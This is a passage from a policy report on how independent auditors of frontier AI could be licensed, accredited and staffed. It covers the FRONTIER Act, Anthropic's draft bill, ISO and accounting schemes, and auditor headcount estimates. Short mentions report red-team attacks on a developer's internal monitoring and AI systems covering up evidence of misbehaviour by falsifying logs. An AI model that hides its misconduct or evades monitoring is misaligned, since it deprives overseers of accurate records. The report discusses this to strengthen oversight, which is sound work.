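- the technical qualifications of their staff and any subcontractors

To grant a licence, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan was adequate to ensure that the models it assessed reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation".

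The second finding may be impossible to make honestly. Under the bill, a level of mitigation is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An IVO would have to estimate, for example, how much a model might speed up drug discovery and weigh that against a small chance that it helps someone start an epidemic. METR, EY and AISI have all avoided that kind of judgement, and there is no agreed method for making it.

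Being independent of the whole industry is harder than being independent of one client. PwC resells ChatGPT and Deloitte trains its staff to help clients use Claude, so either firm might fail that test. METR takes no money from developers but uses their models free of charge. Regulations due within 180 days of enactment would have to settle how much these ties matter.

The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if its plan was misleading, if it seriously departed from the plan, if it lost its independence, if its methods were obsolete, or if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. In the last case, the IVO could defend itself by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix, which the developer then failed to make. Panels of experts on particular risks could advise on granting and revoking licences.

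The bill fixes some weaknesses in the Illinois law. An IVO would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't read it first and delay it. Officials could see the unredacted version. The Under Secretary could also order another assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, much as the engineers in Gujarat re-tested pollution readings. But the developer would still choose its IVO from the licensed firms, and could presumably replace a strict one.

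A licensed IVO would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except where its own wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Immunity would remove one of the main reasons for a university or an accounting firm not to seek a licence. It would also leave a careless IVO with little to lose but its licence and reputation, so the Under Secretary would have to be willing to revoke licences.

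Fathom, which supports the bill, likes that it doesn't write one testing method into law. Competing IVOs could improve their methods, and the government could remove IVOs whose work failed in practice. But much depends on whether officials re-check findings, because otherwise a catastrophe might be the first sign that an IVO's work had failed. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time of events.

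### CAISI's role, and why it disappeared

An earlier version of the bill would have had CAISI license the auditors. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, would have let CAISI's director set qualifications, grant and renew licences, read the audit reports, and suspend or remove auditors. The draft authorised $100 million a year for CAISI for three years and let CAISI charge fees. The licensing system would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it.

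The draft's tests were similar to those in the July bill, except that an applicant's plan had to be adequate for every category of catastrophic risk and the draft didn't mention subcontractors. METR would have struggled to qualify because it lacks expertise in biological weapons. The July bill drops the reference to each category and lets an IVO hire specialists as long as the IVO remains responsible for the whole assessment, so METR could hire SecureBio.

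The June draft also required CAISI to disqualify any auditor that had verified a model that proved inadequately protected, even if the auditor had warned the developer. That would have encouraged auditors to avoid the riskiest developers, which most need an audit.

The July bill moves all these powers to the Under Secretary and gives CAISI no part in licensing. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* defends this arrangement. CAISI currently has no legal authority to regulate. It could supply evaluation methods that both government and industry respect, while other officials handle licences and enforcement. Developers might also be more willing to share models with CAISI if it couldn't punish them or their auditors.

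The change does less to protect licensing from politics. The Secretary of Commerce oversees CAISI and would appoint the Under Secretary. The same department required Anthropic to get an export licence in June, so an evaluator that displeased the government might fear losing its licence. The bill requires grounds for revocation, but what counts as "a material change" in independence could easily be disputed.

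### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has also called for compulsory independent evaluation, in a policy framework described in The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. By October the company was quietly showing lawmakers a draft bill, which Politico published on October 16, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026).

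Under Anthropic's leaked draft bill, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but need no licence. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that developers could pay evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, and that evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. An evaluator could certify its own fitness for the job. Hashim (2026) adds in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the department could never set standards for evaluators, even if methods improved.

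Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The record of auditors chosen by their clients supports this prediction. Under the draft, a harsh finding would also have limited legal force, because the Commerce Department would have to make its own case in federal court to block a model, and the court would give no special weight to an evaluator's conclusions.

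Anthropic has a reason to distrust licensing. A government that can decide who may audit AI companies can use that power against a company it dislikes, and Anthropic has been fighting the Pentagon in court all year. But the draft could have required minimum qualifications and let evaluators appeal to a court if officials refused to register them. Preventing officials from judging competence also protects incompetent evaluators. After the criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite the section that would override state laws. Hashim reports that the company suggested later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

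Both bills would override state laws on frontier AI audits, including the one in Illinois. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in this area. A Virginia law, HB 797, requires a legislative commission to study how the state could license AI auditors. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* predicts that legislators will consider a licensing bill in early 2027. If Congress acted first, Virginia could probably still license auditors but might not be able to require developers to use them.

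### Accreditation through international standards

Accreditation doesn't need a new government agency, because a system for it already exists. It works as a chain.

1. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC publish a standard for companies. ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI: its policies, who is responsible, how it assesses risks and effects on people, and how it corrects mistakes.
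2. A certification firm audits a company against that standard. The auditors first review the documents, then check whether staff follow them. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit every year.
3. An accreditation body audits the certification firm. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules for certifiers, including what its auditors must know. The firm can't certify a system it helped to design.
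4. Accreditation bodies in different countries review one another, so that a certificate from one country is credible elsewhere.

ANAB accredits many American certifiers, and UKAS is Britain's accreditation body. Either can suspend or withdraw a certifier's accreditation. An unaccredited firm can still sell an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in most places, so a buyer has to check for the accreditation body's mark.

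Anthropic announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025. It came from Schellman, which ANAB had accredited to issue such certificates. Schellman is thus an outside auditor that has itself been examined, which is more than most AI evaluators can offer. But the certificate covers Anthropic's management system, and doesn't show whether Claude can help someone make a weapon or whether Anthropic should have released a particular model.

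Suppose a company's procedure requires it to survey staff before each release on whether the model could replace junior researchers. A certifier would check that the company ran the survey, had managers review the results and kept a record. METR found that Anthropic's survey of this kind had badly designed answer options and that Anthropic had misreported one response. A certifier might catch the misreporting if it sampled that record, but the standard doesn't require the certifier to redesign the survey or test the model.

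The standard also lets a company set many of its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the company proposes which activities the certificate covers. Desai herself warns that customers could mistake limited findings for an endorsement of the whole system. ISO/IEC 42001 is useful for auditing records and responsibilities, but a separate standard, with tests of the auditor's skill in evaluating models, would have to cover the rest of the audit.

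### The accountants' scheme for AI agents

The AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, is trying to combine the two kinds of skill. Its joint scheme with AIUC, which also insures AI agents, pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC's certificate, AIUC-1.

In a SOC 2 examination, a licensed accountant reports on a company's controls over information, such as who can see customers' data and how quickly the company revokes a former employee's access. AIUC-1 adds technical tests of the AI agent. A tester might try to make a customer-service agent reveal another customer's records, and repeat the attempt every quarter.

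State boards license accountants and can revoke their licences, and other accounting firms review the quality of their work. AIUC controls its own certificate. Its insurance business may give it a reason to find expensive faults before they lead to claims, but AIUC also wants customers to pass and buy cover.

For frontier developers, the quarterly tests are the most useful part to copy. Three years is a long time for a certificate to last in this industry, even with annual checks.

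### Qualifying people in Britain

The British government's September 2025 roadmap for AI assurance favoured professional certification or registration of individual assessors as a first step. Accrediting whole firms would depend more heavily on technical standards that are still immature. The roadmap promised a group of experts to draw up a voluntary code of ethics and a framework of the skills assessors need. It also announced an £11 million fund for better assurance methods.

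A personal qualification could help university researchers and small nonprofits. A virologist could qualify once and then work on audits led by METR, a university or EY, and none of them would have to build a full certification business. A professional body could also discipline her personally for signing a misleading report.

But an auditor's independence also depends on who employs them. The virologist might be scrupulous while her firm sells the developer millions of pounds' worth of consultancy. She could also be excellent at judging biological tests but know nothing about the theft of model weights, so a general qualification in "AI assurance" might reassure readers more than it should. Separate qualifications for separate tasks would be less misleading.

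### The European code and the evaluators' own standards

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets criteria for evaluators without requiring a licence. Under the code, independent external evaluators should know the risk they are assessing, have experience testing models, and keep information secure. Their finances, operations and management must be independent of the developer, and the developer can't control their conclusions.

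The developer decides whether an evaluator meets these criteria. If it can't find a qualified one after a serious search, it may go ahead without one but must account for the extra uncertainty. This exception is sensible because experts are scarce, but a company could abuse it by not searching hard. The European AI Office can question the developer's decision afterwards.

The code does help with access. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports that the code calls for developers of models with "systemic risks" to give external evaluators free use of them. The code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it in 2025.

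Evaluators are also writing standards for themselves. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* announced a network of independent evaluation organisations and a standard for their work. Evaluators are well placed to know which conditions ruin an evaluation, such as a developer withholding the version of its model without safeguards. A network can expel a member that accepts poor conditions, but the expelled group could go on selling evaluations. Its members also review a field in which many of them know one another.

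Government testing institutes have begun to help new evaluators. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published guidance on automated evaluations, in which a program, often another language model, grades a model's answers. The network expects these to be among the first tests that new evaluators run. The guidance could be the basis for a test of auditors' competence, although automated grading is only a small part of an audit.

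### A board that inspects the auditors

The schemes described so far mainly govern who may begin auditing. The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board also reviews auditors' work. Firms must register with the board before they audit listed companies. It then inspects the largest firms every year and can ban a firm for serious misconduct.

Congress created the board in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, was fully licensed. Weeks after the collapse, Andersen announced that Deloitte had reviewed its quality controls and found them satisfactory. Audit firms' checks on one another had failed, so Congress gave the job to full-time inspectors who didn't work for a competitor.

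Kalkar and colleagues used this board as one model for their proposal on paying AI auditors. A similar board for AI could read METR's notes, re-run some of its tests and see what a developer had asked METR to remove. Readers of a heavily redacted report would then know that someone other than the auditor and the client had seen the evidence. The FRONTIER Act gives some of these powers to the Under Secretary, who could demand the supporting material and order a second assessment, but it doesn't require regular inspections.

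An AI board might have fewer than a dozen frontier audits a year to inspect, while the accounting board has thousands to choose from. The AI board's inspectors would have to come from the same small group of experts as the auditors. The board could also lose political support. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the accounting board and give its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission, but the plan failed in the Senate.

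### Should accreditation come now or later?

| Route | Who tests the auditor | On what | Who can strike it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Under Secretary of Commerce | Written plan, staff, independence from the industry | Under Secretary |
| June draft | CAISI's director | Plan for every category of risk, independence | CAISI's director |
| Anthropic's draft | The evaluator itself | No set standard | Nobody, since there is no licence to lose |
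| ISO accreditation | A body such as ANAB | Ability to audit management systems | The accreditation body |
| AICPA and AIUC | State boards for accountants; AIUC for its own certificate | Accounting skills; AIUC's requirements | The same bodies |
| British plan | A future professional scheme | Skills and ethics | The same scheme |
| European code | The developer | Expertise, security, independence | The developer, by ending the contract |
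| Oversight board | The board | Completed audits | The board |

People who want to wait argue that nobody yet knows enough to write a good test of an auditor. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it is still very hard to build evaluations that measure what they are meant to, and that there is little agreement about the main risks. AISI and its foreign counterparts call evaluation a fast-moving science. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), NIST published only the first public draft of a framework for designing AI evaluations in August 2026 and took comments until October.

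A requirement based on today's tests could soon be useless. Anthropic's tests of whether its models could work autonomously had mostly become too easy by February 2026, so an auditor accredited for its skill in running them could have contributed little. Accreditation rules could also favour applicants who are good at paperwork. A Big Four firm can assign a department to an application, while METR, with about 35 staff, would have to take people off its assessments.

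Official recognition can keep out competitors, as it did among credit rating agencies. From 1975 American regulators relied on ratings from agencies they had recognised. To be recognised, a new agency generally had to show that the market already accepted it, which was hard to do without recognition. By 2000 mergers had left only three recognised agencies, and all three later gave top ratings to mortgage securities that failed. Congress replaced the system with registration in 2006.

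The best evidence against waiting to accredit auditors comes from New York City, which in 2023 began enforcing a law that requires outside audits of hiring software, without accrediting anyone to do them. Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed auditors for *Auditing Work* (2024) and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective system, partly because it never clearly defined an independent auditor. Auditors, software companies and employers decided among themselves what the term meant, in ways that didn't protect job applicants. Frontier AI developers have at least as much reason to prefer a definition that suits them.

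Waiting for methods to settle could also go on indefinitely, because they will keep changing as long as models do. In the meantime, careless firms will be building up clients and a reputation. Accreditation alone wouldn't make auditors honest, though, as Gujarat's pollution auditors held certificates and still made up readings.

The two sides are partly arguing about different rules. A regulator could now require all auditors to disclose their funding, keep evidence, refuse to audit their own work and report every limit on their access, because these rules don't depend on the state of AI science. Competence tests could follow one task at a time. Penetration testing is ready for such a test, since bodies such as CREST already examine testers and accredit their firms, but nobody could yet write a comparable exam on detecting whether a model is hiding its aims.

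For those less settled tasks, a regulator could give provisional licences to groups with a record of finding real faults, and review the licences every year. The FRONTIER Act gives the regulator a strong reason to do something like this, because the largest developers have to hire an IVO only after the Under Secretary has licensed one that can take on a client. If the first test were so strict that nobody passed, those developers would not have to hire one.

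## How many qualified people the work would take

Every scheme for licensing or paying auditors needs enough qualified auditors. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas who teaches some of the skills auditors need, doubts there are enough. In *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026), he says that "the AI universe is a very small one" and that very few people can answer the technical and governance questions an audit raises.

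### Who does this work now

METR had 35 staff in August 2026, according to *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site 金融界 that relayed a *Business Insider* report. METR's staff page lists 25 technical staff and seven operations staff, and lists leaders and policy staff separately.

METR's money has grown much faster than its team. Impala's charity profile, *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*, lists revenue of $13.6 million and expenses of $8.2 million for 2025. METR said in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that it could use about $5 million in 2026 for each of three lines of work. The $71 million it had raised by August is more than eight times its 2025 expenses.

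AISI is several times larger. In 2025 it reported more than 100 technical staff, some of whom do research that no audit would need, and funding of about £66 million a year. CAISI's predecessor started with up to $10 million from Congress in 2024. Current headcounts for CAISI and Apollo Research are harder to find, but Apollo has committed six people to OpenAI for four months.

Counting everyone who evaluates AI would give a much bigger number. Curi points out that many companies, including the defence contractor Booz Allen, evaluate AI for clients. But Eric Syphard, Booz Allen's head of AI, told her that many evaluations focus on performance and leave out, for example, how often a model creates software vulnerabilities. The people who run those tests could become safety auditors, but many would need training first.

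Developers also want the same few groups to assess them. METR has six people at Anthropic, nearly a quarter of METR's technical staff if all six are technical, and has agreed to assess OpenAI too. Putting six people into each of the six companies that signed the White House accord would take 36 people, more than METR employed in August.

### Pay and hiring

METR pays well for a nonprofit. Its job advertisement *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* offers $286,000 to $503,000 a year, and its *Careers* page describes base salaries as competitive with the top AI companies. But a nonprofit has no shares to offer, so a researcher who expects a developer's shares to multiply in value would give up a lot by moving to one. AISI has a harder time recruiting because it also pays lower salaries.

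Barnes once wrote that METR's central constraint was growing its team, and she partly blamed fundraising, given the "skyrocketing comp" at AI companies. By August 2026, 金融界 reports, she was saying that METR could raise the money it needed but that a shortage of talent was holding it back. She said METR would ideally be many times its present size. Barnes has an interest in persuading people to join her field, but METR is a charity that depends on donations, so she has little reason to say that money isn't the problem.

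The accounting firms are looking for some of the same people, and PwC's chair has said his firm can't find enough AI engineers. The Irish Times reports that about four-fifths of the Big Four's technical AI jobs required coding skills in 2025, up from three-fifths in 2021, so retraining accountants would fill few of them. A recruiter told the paper that the firms struggle to hire people with these skills away from technology companies.

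People move from developers to evaluators. Barnes worked with DeepMind's chief scientist and then at OpenAI, according to METR's *Beth Barnes*, and Curi reports that an Anthropic employee recently left for METR. Evaluators also recruit from one another, which adds nobody to the field. Ryan Greenblatt, whom Redwood Research lent to METR for the investigation at OpenAI, is now on METR's list of technical staff. METR has also brought new people into the field by hiring researchers from leading doctoral programmes.

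### How much work an audit takes

Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. He probably overstates this, since an auditor can notice a missing signature without having managed a product launch. But his rule is a useful guide to the kinds of knowledge a team needs. It gives a team of 12, with a lead auditor and one person each for initial training, reinforcement learning, evaluations, safeguards, monitoring, computing infrastructure, information security, biological weapons, hacking, law and corporate governance.

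A simple formula turns team size into a number of auditors:

people needed = developers × team size × weeks per audit × audits per year ÷ (working weeks × share of time on audits)

Suppose a team of 12 audits each of six developers once a year and takes ten weeks each time. That comes to 720 person-weeks a year. If auditors work 44 weeks a year and spend 70% of that time on audits, each supplies 30.8 weeks, so the work needs about 23 full-time people. If recent ties to developers ruled out half of everyone qualified, there would need to be about 47 qualified people, or about 187 if audits were quarterly.

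Some of these inputs have better sources than others. Six companies signed the White House accord, while METR compared the safety policies of 12, according to Longterm Wiki's *METR's analysis of 12 companies*. The number of audits depends on the law, and Illinois will require one a year. A Massachusetts bill, the Mass Wins Act, would add an evaluation of catastrophic risk roughly every four months, Irwin reports, bringing the total to four pieces of work a year. Legislators were still negotiating over the bill in mid-November.

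The amount of work in each audit is much harder to pin down, because nobody has yet done a full one:

- One METR researcher spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring, according to METR's *动态*, the Chinese version of its updates page.
- METR's study of the pace of research at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half people for 11 weeks, or about 28 person-weeks.
- Apollo's six people at OpenAI will put in about 104 person-weeks if they work there full-time.

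Each of these covers only part of a company's safety practices, so 120 person-weeks for a whole audit may be too low. Brundage and colleagues expect a level 2 audit to last months at least. If it took 20 people half a year, which is only a guess, that would be 520 person-weeks.

The table changes one input at a time and keeps the rest as they were in the first example. The number of working weeks and the share of time spent on audits are assumptions.

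| Input | Range | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 6 to 12 | 23 to 47 |
| Work per audit | 28 to 520 person-weeks | 5 to 101 |
| Full audits per year | 1 to 4 | 23 to 94 |
| Share of time on audits | 80% down to 50% | 20 to 33 |

The number of people needed depends most on how thorough each audit is. Illinois requires annual audits but doesn't specify how thorough they must be, so the developer and the auditor it hires decide. Frequency has the next largest effect, though extra evaluations don't have to be full audits. If Massachusetts-style evaluations each took as much work as METR's study at Anthropic, evaluating six developers would take about 39 people, compared with 94 for four full audits a year.

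Even 23 people would be nearly all of METR's technical staff. AISI and METR together have enough technical staff for the middle estimates, but both would have to drop other work. AISI also doesn't certify companies, and METR mostly prefers to study risk.

Salaries would be a smaller obstacle. At the pay METR advertised, employing 94 people would cost $27–47 million a year, before computing and other overheads. Koivula and Tlaie's proposed fund would raise $10–50 million from each leading company.

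Better figures would help governments decide how much auditing to require. Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, donors, investors and insurers to pay for public reports, at least quarterly, on how much audit capacity exists and how fast it is growing.

### Shortages that a total can hide

Suppose every audit team needs one biologist who also understands how to test models. Annual audits of six developers would keep only two such biologists busy on average, but if all six developers wanted their audits in the same ten weeks, the work would take six biologists. A pool of 60 auditors with two of these biologists could staff only two complete teams at once, however many good engineers it had.

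Shared deadlines make such a rush more likely. The White House accord gives every signatory until December 31 to hire an auditor, and the Illinois requirement begins the same day for all the developers it already covers. A regulator could stagger the dates so that one biologist could work on several audits in turn. Audits that follow a new model would be harder to stagger, because developers often release models within days of one another.

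The shortage is worse for tasks that need two rare qualifications. Few people can judge whether a model gives useful help with a biological weapon, and even fewer also hold a security clearance. Penetration testers are easier to find because they come from an established industry. A regulator that counted only the total number of auditors might think it had enough, even if almost none of them could work on the most dangerous subject.

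### Mixed teams, secondments and training

Mixed teams, drawn from several organisations, are the quickest way to reduce the need for scarce specialists. In the 12-person team, an accounting firm might supply the lead auditor and the governance specialist, a law firm the lawyer, and a security company the two people who work on hacking and information security. That would leave seven places for people who know frontier AI or biological weapons, and cut the demand for them from 23 to about 14. Brundage and colleagues warn that such teams can vary in quality and leave it unclear who is responsible, so some of the time saved would go on coordination.

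Secondments, in which an employer lends someone for a fixed period, add auditors only if the person comes from outside the existing pool of auditors. For example, METR could borrow a virologist from a university for six months, but borrowing a researcher from Apollo would leave a gap there. A developer could lend engineers to audits of other companies, but they would be examining their employer's competitors and would see those companies' secrets.

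Training adds people more slowly. Brundage and colleagues propose a basic qualification in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with further qualifications in subjects such as biosecurity. People without a qualification could still do limited technical work on an audit and learn on the job. Brundage and colleagues think graduate students and other academics are especially promising, since many already have the technical skills and might welcome the extra income.

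Irwin reports in *Transformer* that training enough auditors may take longer than many people realise. Representative Sara Jacobs told the publication that a bill she is writing with Don Beyer would have the government do some of the work while private auditors build capacity. That would help if the government had spare experts, but CAISI and AISI recruit from the same small field as private auditors do.

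### Letting AI do part of the audit

AI can already do some audit work. In September 2026, Cherry Hill Advisory began offering external quality assessments by a team of mostly AI agents (Gaetano, 2026, *Cherry Hill Advisory touts AI agent-led EQAs*). These assessments are outside reviews of a company's internal audit department. The investigators at OpenAI could not have read their 1,300 transcripts in six days without AI. METR has released Hawk, its software for running large numbers of evaluations, so other groups don't have to build their own.

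The time AI saves depends on the task. AI can compare thousands of records with a developer's written rules, repeat an evaluation overnight, or monitor a product for changes after the auditors leave. It is less useful for persuading a nervous engineer to talk or deciding whether the evidence justified a release. If AI halved the time needed for half of the work, the first example would require about 18 people instead of 23.

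The best models for audit work often come from companies that need auditing. An auditor that uses Claude to examine Anthropic risks sharing the blind spots of the system it is checking. Switching to an OpenAI model may not remove those blind spots, because different companies train their models on much of the same public text. It would also send Anthropic's confidential files through a competitor's product, and Anthropic would probably refuse unless OpenAI had no way to see them. OpenAI could also withdraw the model, perhaps just before its own audit.

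An auditor could avoid the confidentiality problem by running a model with openly available weights on its own computers. That model might be too weak to analyze what a more capable system had done, though it could still sort documents.

To test how far to trust these tools, auditors could plant known faults in a set of records and count how many the AI finds. They could also give the same records to models from two developers and have a person examine the disagreements. People should also read a random sample of the records both models passed, since both can miss the same fault.

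The records an AI auditor reads may be false. METR warned in October that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and said companies should treat the tools that record the systems' actions as critical to security. An AI auditor working from a falsified log could miss the misconduct even if it read the log correctly.

### Would cooling-off rules empty the pool?

Curi reports that AI companies and safety officials defend close ties by saying that the research community has always been small and close-knit and that developers' employees are well suited to evaluating models. If most qualified people have worked for a developer, making them wait before they audit could leave too few people to do the job.

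The rule's effect depends on which audits it covers. Suppose auditors came straight from six developers, in equal numbers, and each stayed in auditing for four years. At any time, about a quarter of them would have left a developer within the past 12 months. A one-year ban on auditing any developer would raise the pool needed in the first example from 23 people to about 31. A one-year ban on auditing only their former employer would raise it to about 24, because it would exclude about one auditor in 24 from each audit.

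Real auditors won't be spread so evenly, and some may still hold shares they can't sell when a one-year ban ends. Still, only a much stricter rule than the usual one would exclude half the pool. The serious difficulty is in rare specialisms. If only three people can assess a particular biological test and two have just left the company under audit, even a mild rule leaves one. Letting one of those two work on that test as a subcontractor, as Brundage and colleagues suggest, would do much less damage than dropping the rule for everyone.

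A cooling-off period can't address every tie to a developer. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. But METR's spokesperson told Curi that he joined after the investigation ended. An auditor in that position could avoid auditing OpenAI and still audit Google or Anthropic.

Disqualifying a whole organisation because of its employees' ties could empty the pool of qualified people. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if its staff faced accountants' independence rules. That would remove all 25 of its technical staff from the audit, including any with no connection to Anthropic. A large accounting firm can often replace a conflicted employee with someone from another office, but METR has one small team. A regulator would therefore have to decide whether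 it was enough to keep the conflicted people off the audit and away from its findings.

Waiting periods for auditors who want to join a developer may discourage people from becoming auditors at all. A 28-year-old engineer might turn down METR if it meant a year without work before moving to OpenAI. The auditing body could pay people while they wait. For ten people leaving each year, this would cost about $3–5 million at METR's advertised pay, which METR could now afford but most university laboratories could not.
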